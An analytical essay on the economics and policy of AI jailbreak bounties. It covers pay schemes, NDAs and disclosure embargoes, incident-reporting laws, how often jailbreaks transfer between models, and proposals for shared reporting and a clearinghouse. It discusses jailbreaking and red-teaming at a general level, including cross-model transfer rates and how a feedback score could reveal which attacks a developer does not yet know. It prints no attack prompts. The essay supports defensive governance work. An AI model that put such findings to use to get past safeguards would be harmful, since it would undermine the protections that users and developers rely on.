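Everyone got a fixed fee. The control group's bonus depended only on harassment, while the other group's depended on harassment multiplied by novelty. In the first experiment, run in April 2025, novelty ranged from 0 to 1, so novelty could only reduce the bonus. In the second, in July, it ranged from 1 to 2, so novelty could only increase it. For a reply that scored 0.8 for harassment and was 30% of the way up the novelty scale, the bonuses would be:

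| Group | Calculation | Share of the basic bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Control, both experiments | 0.8 | 80% |
| Novelty group, first experiment | 0.8 × 0.3 | 24% |
| Novelty group, second experiment | 0.8 × 1.3 | 104% |

Rehse and colleagues measured success as harassment multiplied by novelty, so a good result had to be both harassing and novel. They predicted that the novelty group would do better, but it did slightly worse in both experiments, because its members became less successful at producing harassment and their best replies were hardly more novel. The researchers think people found it too difficult to pursue two goals at once.

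The evidence that novelty pay does harm is weaker than it looks. After their prediction failed, the researchers tested the opposite one and got p-values of 0.025 and 0.037. Testing for a difference in either direction would roughly double these, to 0.05 and 0.07. The experiments still give good reason to doubt that this simple kind of novelty pay helps much.

The draft also reports that novelty pay produced more value per euro in the first experiment and less in the second. That follows largely from the payment formulas. Even with the same replies, the novelty group would have cost less in the first experiment and more in the second.

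The novelty group showed some signs of exploring. Its members' own messages were slightly more varied, and among replies above a minimum level of harassment, those from the novelty group were more novel. A market could therefore pay extra for novelty only above a minimum level of harm. Rehse and colleagues also suggest asking testers to find unfamiliar topics first and consider harm afterwards.

Higher pay didn't produce more effort either. In the second experiment, the novelty group could earn up to twice as much as the control group for the same harassment, but its members didn't send significantly more messages. This agrees only loosely with the low elasticity in software, because the participants didn't know that another group had different terms and had all already agreed to three chats.

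We can't conclude much about expert testers from people who spent about 35 minutes insulting an old, weak model for less than £10 an hour. An expert who knows a dozen kinds of attack can choose the least common one and still know how to carry it out. The draft concludes that no payment scheme can make up for a lack of skill.

Participants saw their novelty score at once, which would be useful even to an expert. Someone who submits a jailbreak to Anthropic can't know whether it is "novel" until the company decides, because confidentiality terms keep other people's finds secret. A live score could save a tester from spending a week writing up a duplicate. It would need care, though, because an attacker who got into the programme could use the score to check which techniques the developer didn't yet know about.

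### What rewards leave out

Short programmes miss flaws that people find when the programme isn't open. In May 2025, Anthropic took applications for an invited bounty that closed on the 18th, after about a week. A tester who had a good idea the next day could no longer submit it for payment. Anthropic and OpenAI now run their biology bounties continuously, which largely solves this problem for the people they accept. But OpenAI stopped paying for jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 when GPT-5.6 replaced it in the bounty, whether or not customers were still using the older model.

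A more lasting problem with paying only for success is that some useful work goes unpaid. A developer benefits from knowing that a skilled person spent 100 hours on a model and found nothing, particularly if that person recorded what they tried. It would also benefit from monthly checks that old fixes still work. Developers would do better to pay for both jobs by the hour, although they can't easily tell whether a tester who found nothing searched hard. Combining a modest fee with a bonus for finds, as the ZEW experiments did, gives testers some security and still gives them a reason to try.

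Paying for reports could also make testers less willing to help for free. A tester who used to report flaws as a public service might feel insulted by $250, or might stop reporting anything a bounty excludes. There is little sign of this so far. Shortly after Fable 5's release, a hacker publicly claimed to have jailbroken it, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, although Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak. Some people evidently still try to break models for an audience. The good reports that curl still receives without a bounty suggest that withdrawing payment needn't destroy goodwill either, though AI tools may account for some of those reports.

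Criminals may offer more than a developer does, but bounties don't have to match their prices, because most testers would accept much less to stay within the law. A jailbreak of a hosted model is also risky to buy, since the developer might block it the next day. That should make it sell for less than a comparable software vulnerability, which still works on unpatched computers. But a seller can sell the same jailbreak several times, and a bounty can't compete for jailbreaks outside its scope. Google, for example, doesn't pay testers for getting Gemini to give dangerous answers.

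## Do disclosure rules and secrecy agreements keep testers away?

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for biology jailbreaks only if the tester first signs an NDA. The tester may earn tens of thousands of dollars but can't publish the finding without the company's consent, and some testers value publication more than the money.

### Four rules for publishing a finding

A tester who finds a jailbreak might publish it at once, after a fixed embargo, only with the developer's consent, or never. Each rule has different effects on the tester, the developer, the model's users and attackers:

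| Rule | Tester | Developer | Users | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | Gets credit immediately | Has to fix the flaw in a hurry and in public | Face more attacks until the fix, but know of the danger | Get a working jailbreak for free |
| Publish after an embargo | Gets credit on a known date | Has time for a fix and a reason not to waste it | Face only attackers who found the flaw themselves | Have to search until the embargo ends |
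| Publish only with consent | May never get credit | Controls when bad news comes out | Depend on the developer's own reasons to hurry | Can use any flaw they find for longer if the developer is slow |
| Never publish | Gets only money | Avoids embarrassment | Can't tell which developer is safest | Learn nothing from the tester |

An embargo ends on its own, but a rule requiring the developer's consent lets the developer prolong the silence. A policy's wording can obscure which of the two applies. In its bounty policy for ordinary software vulnerabilities, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and asks them to coordinate the timing. But it also tells them to disclose nothing until it confirms in writing, and it sets no deadline for doing so. A researcher who follows the policy strictly therefore needs Anthropic's consent to publish.

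A tester who posts a flaw before reporting it may also not get paid for it. OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes flaws that are already widely known, according to Help Net Security.

### What publication is worth to a tester

Academics need papers to get jobs, and freelance testers need public findings to attract clients. Invitation-only bounties also ask applicants for a track record, but testers bound by a non-disclosure agreement can add little to theirs from their successes in the programme. For example, participants in Anthropic's biology bounty may say that they took part, but not what they found.

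Publication also gives testers some power over the developer, because a company that knows a jailbreak will become public on a certain date has a reason to fix it by then. Testers who have signed away the right to publish can ask for a fix but can't set that kind of deadline.

Suppose a doctoral student has a 10% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. A paper about a successful attack would be worth $10,000 to her career, and one about safeguards that withstood her attack would be worth $4,000. If she is free to publish, her expected gain is 10% × $10,000 + 90% × $4,000 = $4,600. If she joins a bounty program that pays $35,000 for a success but forbids her to publish, her expected gain is $3,500. The bounty would have to be $46,000 to match the expected gain from publishing.

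Most of the difference comes from failed searches. The bounty pays nothing for them, and an NDA can also stop a tester from writing about them. Anthropic's terms, for instance, forbid participants to reveal details of the safeguards or information about the models they tested. These limits don't matter to a tester who never wanted to publish. The bounty also removes most of the risk that a tester will lose her account, which could make it the better choice.

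Some evidence suggests that NDAs put people off. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, mostly criticized OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty. Commenters objected that the NDA silenced participants and that participants had no recourse if OpenAI rejected their work. One wrote that the subject interested them but that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask." Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty pioneer who reviewed Amazon's report on Fable 5, also doubts that people should sign an NDA to tell a company about its faults, especially when it may not pay them.

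These comments come from people who object strongly enough to speak up, so they don't show how many skilled testers declined to apply or how many signed without minding. NDAs may even increase testing, because developers can share more with people who promise to keep quiet. For example, Anthropic gives dangerous questions to participants in its biology bounty.

### How long should an embargo last?

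*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) presents an economic model in which a body acting in the public interest, such as CERT/CC, decides how long to keep a vulnerability secret, and the vendor decides when to release a patch. The vendor bears only part of its customers' losses, so it typically patches later than would be best for society. The public body can get the vendor to patch sooner by shortening the secrecy period, and the vendor sometimes releases the patch on the day that period ends.

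Suppose it costs a developer $900,000 ÷ t to fix a flaw in t days, so a ten-day fix costs $90,000 and a ninety-day fix costs $10,000. Attackers who have already found the flaw do $1,000 of harm a day, and publication raises this to $20,000 a day until the developer fixes the flaw. The developer bears a tenth of the harm and chooses the repair date that minimizes its total cost.

| Publication | Fix ready | Total cost of the fix and the harm |
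|---|---|---|
| At once | Day 21 | $467,000 |
| Day 10 | Day 21 | $277,000 |
| Day 30 | Day 30 | $60,000 |
| Day 60 | Day 60 | $75,000 |
| Never | Day 95 | $104,000 |

If nobody ever publishes, the developer takes 95 days to fix the flaw, because it ignores nine tenths of the harm. With a 30-day embargo, it finishes on day 30, because each further day would save it less than $1,000 and cost it $2,000. A ten-day embargo is too short. The developer misses the deadline because meeting it would cost too much, and attackers can exploit the published flaw for 11 days.

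The model depends on publication making vendors work faster, and good evidence supports this. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, used records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus and found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If the chance of a patch was 1% a day before publication, it would be about 2.5% a day afterwards, and the average wait would fall from 100 days to 40.

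Vendors also responded faster to more severe vulnerabilities, and open-source projects were faster than companies that keep their code private. A second dataset gave similar results. But the publication dates were not random, so disclosed vulnerabilities may have differed in other ways from those that were still secret. The study measured how soon patches came out, so it provides little evidence about whether a hurried fix to an AI model would work.

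In practice, software researchers settled on an embargo of 90 days, with a possible 30-day extension. Landolt and colleagues explain that this gives defenders a head start under three conditions:

- Attackers don't already know about the vulnerability.
- The vendor can patch it before someone else finds it.
- Users install the patch before attackers can study it and work out how to exploit the vulnerability.

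AI has weakened all three. For instance, attackers used to need days or weeks to turn a patch into a working attack, and can now do it in hours.

In January 2027, Anthropic will shorten its embargo on vulnerabilities it finds in other people's software from 90 days to 30 for serious vulnerabilities and 45 for the rest, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, will go from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Project Zero will apply one deadline to all vulnerabilities because it thinks severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find them.

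A shorter deadline helps only if the people who receive the report can meet it. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Some reports may have been recent, and some maintainers may have fixed vulnerabilities without telling Anthropic. Still, many projects seem unable to keep up, and for them a 30-day embargo could work like the ten-day one in the example. Anthropic seems aware of this, since it tries to send a patch with each report and recently gave maintainers another 30 days for serious vulnerabilities that had passed the old deadline.

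The developer of a hosted AI model has an easier job because users have nothing to install and attackers can't take apart a safety classifier that runs on the developer's servers. Once a complete fix is in place, there is little reason to continue the embargo.

How much an embargo protects users also depends on how easily attackers could find the flaw themselves. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* presents a model in which disclosure can be the best policy only if attackers can easily search for new vulnerabilities. Keeping a Grok 4.5 jailbreak secret would barely hinder attackers, who could easily find another, but an embargo on a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 would protect users far more.

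### When a fix is only partial

In the 30-day example, the fix ended all the harm, but fixes to AI models seldom do that. Suppose that after the fix, people who have read about the jailbreak can still do 5% of the harm by trying variants. Five percent of $20,000 a day is $1,000 a day, the same harm users suffered before the fix. Users would have been better off if the details had stayed secret until the developer had also blocked the variants.

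This is a good argument for withholding the working prompt, but a weaker one for withholding everything. A tester could disclose on day 30 that the jailbreak existed, what kind of harm it allowed and how long the developer took to respond, then publish the method later. That would keep most of the pressure on the developer and give the tester some of the credit. Barton-Cooper's account of his Grok jailbreak similarly describes what kind of help the model gave but not how he got it.

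Someone still has to decide when the variants are under control. If the developer decides, it can use a partial fix as an excuse to delay publication indefinitely, because it can always find another variant to work on. An outside retest would be a better way to decide, with a final date after which the tester may publish at least a summary.

### Anthropic's two channels

Anthropic runs two programmes for jailbreaks, with nearly opposite terms:

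| | Biology programme | Hacking channel |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
| What it covers | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information on biological threats | Jailbreaks that get hacking help from Claude Fable 5 |
| Payment | Up to $35,000 | None |
| NDA | Yes | No |
| Publication | Only with Anthropic's express consent, even after a fix | Yes, once the tester has agreed the timing with Anthropic |
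| Reports to other developers | Not clearly allowed | Explicitly allowed |

The March 2026 biology terms also favour Anthropic in a way unrelated to safety. They let the company use, share or publish whatever participants submit, indefinitely and without further obligation to them. Anthropic has supplied bounty submissions for published research on jailbreaks, so a tester who found a jailbreak may see it in someone else's paper before being free to write their own.

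Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the paid programme as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the March terms mention only biological threats. They also argue that testers who are not accepted have nowhere safe to report a jailbreak for such weapons, which is too strong a claim in Anthropic's case. In May 2025, Anthropic said it would also accept reports of universal jailbreaks for biological threats alongside the invited programme. Its bounty policy of May 2026 gives an email address for jailbreaks of any kind, so a tester with a nerve-agent jailbreak can report it without joining a programme. But the policy offers no payment for emailed reports and doesn't make clear whether its promise on publication applies to them.

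There don't appear to be any public figures on how many reports either programme has received under its current terms. Even if Anthropic published them, they wouldn't isolate the effect of the NDA, because the programmes also differ in subject, pay and who can enter. Anthropic could test this better by offering a narrower NDA to a random half of applicants to the biology programme, then comparing how many in each half signed and what they found.

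OpenAI's agreement is at least as broad as Anthropic's. Under its terms, "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA," according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Because the agreement covers communications, it could stop a tester from complaining in public that OpenAI had ignored or underrated a report.

Neither company's NDA clearly allows a tester to tell other developers about a transferable flaw, but other Anthropic policies do. As of February 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* encouraged researchers to work with other AI organisations, and in its 2026 bounty policy Anthropic promises never to restrict reports of similar vulnerabilities elsewhere. Testers may therefore warn Anthropic's rivals about ordinary vulnerabilities and hacking jailbreaks, but it is unclear whether they may do so for the jailbreaks that could do the most harm.

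### The case for secrecy

Secrecy is easiest to defend for jailbreaks that could help someone make a weapon of mass destruction. Nobody can reverse a pandemic the way a company can restore its systems from backups after a computer attack. An attacker also needs to succeed only once. If a fix blocks 99% of attempts with a known jailbreak, and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, unless the developer closes their account first.

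Instructions for growing a pathogen remain useful to an attacker after the developer has blocked the jailbreak that produced them, whereas a published software vulnerability loses most of its value once everyone has installed the patch. A novice might learn which problems to work on even from the questions in Anthropic's test set.

These arguments justify keeping some things secret permanently, especially harmful answers and prompts that may still work. They don't justify forbidding testers to say that a jailbreak existed, how serious it was or how long the developer took to fix it. An attacker gains little from that information, but it helps customers and governments compare developers.

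Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower NDA along these lines. It would keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential, but let testers describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the flaw or a reasonable period has passed. Testers could also notify government bodies and any other developer whose models have the same flaw. This would restore a freedom that researchers had under the older custom in software, before NDAs removed it, to tell other affected parties in private during an embargo.

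The proposal should keep much of the value testers get from publishing. The doctoral student could write about a failed attempt and at least announce a successful one. But the proposal doesn't define how general the description has to be. A short description gives attackers very little information if the jailbreak combines techniques that are already public, but a single sentence might be enough for an expert to reproduce one that relies on a new idea. The developer would need a chance to object to such a sentence, and someone independent would have to settle the dispute, or the rule would become a consent rule again.

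Anthropic has relaxed secrecy agreements before. In 2026, through Project Glasswing, it gave a group of companies access to its Mythos model so they could find vulnerabilities in important software. The original agreements restricted what the companies could share, partly because they had asked for confidentiality. According to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*, Anthropic later let them share their findings with other companies, governments, the press and the public. If every finding had gone through Anthropic, it could have become a bottleneck. The same could happen with a jailbreak that works on several developers' models if only the first developer to hear about it may tell the others.

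### Do incident-reporting laws change anything?

Some laws now require developers, but not outside testers, to report certain problems to a government. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour deadline for large developers starting in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

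The laws mostly cover events, such as deaths or a loss of control over a model. A jailbreak that only a tester has used would not normally count, so a developer can usually receive a report of it without having to tell any government. These laws therefore give developers no direct reason to seek or avoid most flaw reports.

A tester's report could still lead a developer to discover an incident. Suppose a tester reports a jailbreak, and the developer searches its records for similar conversations and finds that someone used the same method in a deadly attack. California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a cynical company might prefer not to search. But not searching is risky, because the police or a journalist might trace the attack to the model anyway. California also lets members of the public report incidents directly to the state. The state's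 fines, of up to $1 million per violation, are small for the largest developers, which probably have more to fear from lawsuits and bad publicity.

The EU's code of practice gives developers a slightly stronger reason to listen to outsiders. It suggests that developers look for signs of serious incidents in sources such as news reports and research papers, and that they tell users and other third parties how to report such incidents. A developer that follows this advice needs a working channel for incident reports, which testers could also use to report flaws.

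An NDA could interfere with these laws. A tester in a private bounty might find evidence that a jailbreak has already hurt someone, but not know whether the contract allows them to tell the state of California. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an exception for government bodies, which would remove that doubt.

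## Does sharing reports and fixes between developers raise or lower the supply?

The value of sharing depends on how often a jailbreak of one model also works on others. An NDA that stops a tester from warning other developers about a jailbreak does little harm if the jailbreak works on only one developer's model, but if it works on models from four developers, three of them keep running a model with a flaw that the tester has already found and written up.

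### How often do jailbreaks transfer?

In 2023, Zou and colleagues found that attack text they had developed on small, freely available models also worked on commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. Longpre and colleagues still cite that paper when discussing flaws that affect many systems at once.

More recent measurements suggest that jailbreaks often transfer between models but also often fail to. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks, tested harmful prompts built against one model on other models. The attack that transferred best succeeded about 43% of the time on average. If we loosely treat that rate as the chance that a jailbreak of one developer's model works on each of the other three developers' models, the jailbreak would affect about 2.3 of the four developers on average. In the earlier example, that would cut the value of the find from $52,000 to about $30,000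 for society, and from $12,000 to about $7,000 for the developers.

Nearly identical models can be most vulnerable to different jailbreaks. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* compares 150 small models with the same safety training. When two models were trained on the same data from different random seeds, the most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both in only 27% of pairs. But the most effective tenth of prompts for one model worked only about 7% less often on the other, and about 8% less often when the data also differed. A developer that hears only about a rival's worst jailbreak may therefore learn little about its own worst one, but would probably find the rival's whole collection useful. Jailbreaks probably transfer less often between commercial models, because their developers use different safety training and classifiers.

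*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) found that a jailbreak transfers better from one model to another when it works strongly on the first and when the two models represent text in similar ways. Attacks also transferred better after the researchers trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless prompts, which suggests that the similarity helps cause the transfer. A company that trains its model on a rival's answers may therefore give it some of the rival model's flaws.

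Sharing probably benefits developers with weak safeguards most. Anthropic would learn little from a typical report on Grok 4.5. But a jailbreak strong enough to get past Claude Fable 5's safeguards might well work on models with weaker ones, so Anthropic would give more than it received.

### Who pays when developers share?

In the four-developer example, the tester's work and legal risk, less the credit, come to $11,000, and each developer saves $3,000 by fixing the flaw. The table gives the tester's position in thousands of dollars, supposing that the flaw does affect all four:

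| Arrangement | Developers who learn of the flaw | Pay | Tester's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester tells one developer, which keeps the report to itself | 1 | 3 | −8 |
| Tester tells all four, and each pays | 4 | 12 | +1 |
| Tester tells one developer, which shares the report for free | 4 | 3 | −8 |
| Tester tells a joint fund, which informs all four | 4 | 12 | +1 |

If developers share reports for free, every developer gets the report, but a tester who needs the money won't produce it. With a joint fund, the tester receives the full payment and reports the flaw once instead of four times. If each extra report took $500 worth of work, reporting to all four developers separately would leave the tester with a net loss (−0.5).

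Free sharing may also discourage developers from paying at all, because if one purchase informs everyone, each developer would rather somebody else made it. Suppose a report is worth 3 to each developer and the bounty is only 2. A developer that pays gains 3 − 2 = 1, so a single developer would always pay. When there are several, a developer that waits gains 3 if somebody else pays and nothing otherwise, so it is indifferent between paying and waiting when the chance that somebody else pays is one third. If n developers all pay with the same probability and each is indifferent, the chance that nobody pays is (2/3)^(n/(n−1)), which is 44% for two developers and 58% for four.

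However, sharing increases the benefit of each report that testers do submit. Suppose 100 testers each report one flaw to one developer, and are willing to do so for their current pay. Each fix is worth 13 to society, so their work provides 1,300 in total. If the developers shared the reports, the same work would provide 5,200.

Sharing reduces the supply of reports only if testers could otherwise have collected payment from several developers. It cuts those testers' pay by three quarters, from 12 to 3. In software bounties, 10% more pay is estimated to bring 1–2% more valid reports. If that estimate holds for so large a change, the cut would lose 13–24% of these testers' reports. On these figures, free sharing does more good than harm unless at least three quarters of testers already report to all four developers and collect from each.

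Hardly any testers today can get paid by more than one developer for the same jailbreak, because the NDAs for the paid biology bounties don't clearly allow it and most other jailbreaks earn nothing. If developers shared reports for free, testers would lose little income now, though developers could be slower to start paying for other jailbreaks.

### When does sharing replace spending on security?

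Economists asked a similar question about companies sharing information on computer attacks, which the US government had begun to encourage. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that share part of what they learn from their own security spending. Each firm benefits from some of the other's spending, so it spends less itself. Security may rise, fall or stay the same, depending on how easily one firm's spending can replace the other's.

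As a simple example of the middle case, suppose that a breach costs a firm 10 and happens with probability e^(−X). X is the firm's own spending plus, if the two firms share, half its partner's spending.

| Arrangement | Spending by each firm | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 2.30 | 10% |
| Both share, and each sets its own spending | 1.54 | 10% |
| Both share, and they agree on spending | 1.81 | 6.7% |

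Sharing by itself lets each firm cut its spending by a third but makes neither safer. If the firms also agree on how much to spend, they become safer and still save money. But a firm can do even better by taking its partner's information and giving nothing back. The partner then has to spend 2.30, while the free rider needs to spend only 1.15. If both firms try this, sharing ends and both return to spending 2.30. Gordon and colleagues likewise conclude that, in general, firms will break a sharing agreement and spend too little unless they have extra incentives.

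Sharing security information can encourage firms to spend more on security if better security attracts customers. In *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, Gal-Or and Ghose model a market where a firm's security spending and the information it shares both affect demand for its products. A firm in such a market has reason to spend more if a rival's information makes each dollar of its security spending more effective.

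Either effect could occur with AI models. If Anthropic passes on every jailbreak its testers find, OpenAI may decide that it needs fewer testers. But a large set of jailbreaks can also be used to train a safety classifier, which could make OpenAI's safety staff more productive. Sharing data and fixes is therefore less likely to reduce spending than sharing only the flaws that testers find.

Several assumptions in Gordon and colleagues' model don't hold for AI developers. One is that a breach at one firm neither helps nor hurts the other. Customers might leave a developer for a rival after an embarrassing jailbreak, which would give the rival a reason to keep its fixes to itself. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Claude through their cloud services, so they lose sales when a flaw takes it offline. A scandal can hurt competitors in other ways too. After the Fable 5 suspension,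 the White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its latest model (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*).

Developers may also be dishonest about what they share. Gordon and colleagues note that most research on trade associations assumes members tell each other the truth. But an AI developer could share old jailbreaks it has already blocked and withhold the ones that would embarrass it, and its partners would struggle to notice.

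The model also includes only the firms' own losses. In the calculation above, sharing without an agreement on spending makes both firms better off, but the chance of a breach stays at 10%, so sharing does not help anyone else a breach would hurt. Sharing lowers the cost of safety, but developers still decide whether to spend the savings on more safety or keep them.

### What developers share now

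The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs the main information-sharing arrangement between developers. All its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers information about flaws such as jailbreaks, about attempts to break into or manipulate models, and about model capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

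The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) allows recipients to use shared information only for safety and security, for example to improve safeguards, test models or detect misuse. This should make members more willing to share, since a rival can't legitimately use a report to improve its product in other ways.

Some evidence suggests that members use the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, says that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. In May, the forum said that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements". It has not said how many jailbreaks members exchanged or named a flaw that a member fixed as a result. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want it to publish how much members use the channel. Longpre and colleagues found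 little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, though outsiders would see little of any sharing done under a confidential agreement.

The agreement does not include any Chinese developer or SpaceXAI, which would probably gain a lot from it. The forum plans to try sharing with other leading AI companies. The agreement also offers testers nothing directly, because members share what they already know. In the example's terms, it is free sharing among six developers.

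Liability may limit what members pass on. A developer that receives a report from a rival, like one that receives a report from a tester, can no longer say it didn't know about the flaw. The forum also warns that companies will share less if taking part could oblige them to report to a regulator.

Some sharing goes through the government. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic promised to notify officials promptly of significant jailbreaks and to give them the safeguards it builds in response for independent testing. It also promised to send them its reports on malicious users before publication. It did not promise that other developers would hear about the jailbreaks, and its commitments don't bind anyone else. Its work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common severity scale should at least help a company that receives a report judge how urgently to act.

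The US government also has an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, but it is for flaws that AI can find in software, not for jailbreaks. President Trump ordered it on 2 June 2026, in an executive order published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the Treasury and the security agencies must coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, check the findings and help distribute patches. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. The order doesn't mention flaws in the safeguards of AI models.

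The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse in July under the name Gold Eagle. According to Gold, an official told reporters that one aim was to stop people from wasting resources on scanning for and fixing the same vulnerabilities. The programme relies on VINCE, an online system for coordinating vulnerability reports, and has begun taking reports, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) points out that, at the launch, the government had not said which agency would run Gold Eagle day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. The experts in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government had promised too much, but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. Gold Eagle could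 show whether AI companies will cooperate with a central body. Extending it to jailbreaks would require a new mandate and different experts.

### One report for many recipients

In ordinary software, a tester who finds a flaw in many companies' products can ask CERT/CC to coordinate the response. Its staff contact the affected vendors, help them agree on fixes and an embargo, and publish an advisory once the fixes are out. Barton-Cooper and Gleave stress that under this system no single vendor can suppress a finding indefinitely. CERT/CC also accepts reports about AI, but Longpre and colleagues found that AI researchers were even less likely to know about it than about the developers' own channels.

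*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes bringing much of this system to AI. Its 34 authors include specialists in software security, machine learning, law and policy. They recommend standard flaw reports and rules of conduct for testers, broad disclosure programmes with a safe harbour, and better infrastructure for sending each report to everyone the flaw affects. FLARE-AI, the open-source reporting tool, is an attempt to build that infrastructure.

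Before designing it, Longpre and colleagues compared twelve existing reporting systems. Only three let people report anonymously, while nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms asked whether the flaw was already public or soon would be, although recipients said they needed to know this to decide what to handle first.

The team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, including nine people from AI developers, 14 academics and three people from bounty platforms. Testers wanted a short form, while the people who receive reports wanted a detailed one. Some testers tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had found, and the team changed confusing terms and added options for testers who didn't know an answer.

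The resulting form starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could exploit it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. If it involves such images, the form directs the tester to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the material. Otherwise, the answers determine which questions come next. Only six fields are required, but a tester can fill in up to 30.

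If a tester names Claude and Gemini as the affected models, FLARE-AI suggests Anthropic, Google and any relevant coordinators and databases as recipients, and the tester chooses among them. The program then sends each chosen recipient the same report by email or through a direct connection to its systems. The report is machine-readable, so recipients can sort it without retyping it. The tester can also download the report without sending it to anyone. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central copy by default, which leaves attackers less to steal.

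FLARE-AI saves testers from finding and filling in several forms, and lets them tell every developer at once instead of relying on the first one to tell the others. But it doesn't test the jailbreak on each model, grade it, pay for it or require developers to reply.

The tool also can't release a tester from an NDA. Several organisations have committed to connecting their systems to it, but Longpre and colleagues don't say how many reports it has carried. They leave its effect on the number of reports to future research.

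### Could a jailbreak clearinghouse work?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would do much of what FLARE-AI leaves out. It would check testers' identities and accept reports all year. Its staff would grade each jailbreak against a common standard, with help from outside specialists, then tell every affected developer and relevant government bodies at the same time. They would also help developers exchange fixes, for instance by hosting data for training classifiers. After the embargo, the tester could publish with credit and would receive a bounty from a fund that the developers pay into. The clearinghouse would publish how many jailbreaks it received for each model, how serious they were and how long developers took to fix them.

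One clearinghouse could sort reports much more efficiently than several developers working separately. If 19 false reports arrive for each real one, four developers that each receive every report have to make 76 rejections in total, while a clearinghouse makes 19. By pooling their savings, the four could afford to spend about $630 on each rejection, compared with about $160 for one developer alone.

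**Funding** is harder. If each of the four developers puts in 3, the tester gains 1. If one refuses, the pool falls to 9 and the tester would lose 2, so the search doesn't happen and nobody gets the report. A safe harbour would remove the legal risk and turn that loss into a gain of 3, so the search could go ahead without the fourth developer. But that developer would still receive warnings for free, and the others might ask why they were paying.

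The clearinghouse could refuse to warn developers that don't contribute, but that would punish the people the unfixed flaw might hurt. It could instead charge developers in proportion to the number of flaws in their models. That would be fair and would reward good safeguards, but it would give developers with the worst safeguards the strongest reason to stay out. There is a good case for government paying part of the bill, because the public saves 40 in the example, far more than the 13 needed to cover the tester's work and legal risk.

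Grading would be more credible if the clearinghouse did it, but its staff would have to try each jailbreak on every model, which most developers' terms forbid. They would need permission, or a safe harbour, from each developer. A grader that depended on developers' contributions for funding could also become lenient, which is another argument for public money or a compulsory levy.

Each extra recipient also adds a chance of a leak. If each has an independent 2% chance of leaking a report, the chance that at least one does is 8% with four recipients and 45% with 30. Embargoes on security flaws do break. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes two cases from one week in October 2026. News of a serious flaw in PHP, a widely used programming language, leaked a day early, and a batch of Linux flaws went to a public mailing list instead of a private one. In 2018, a six-month embargo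 on the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws broke six days early.

A clearinghouse for jailbreaks could limit the damage by testing each one itself and sending the full prompt only to developers whose models are vulnerable. It could give other developers and the government a description without the prompt, and keep embargoes short for hosted models. For a jailbreak that helps with biological weapons, even a small chance of a leak might be too high until each recipient has shown that it can keep the report secure.

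Developers may object to telling the government at the same time, given what happened to Fable 5. But officials heard about that jailbreak anyway, and a graded report from a neutral body would have given them a better basis for their decision.

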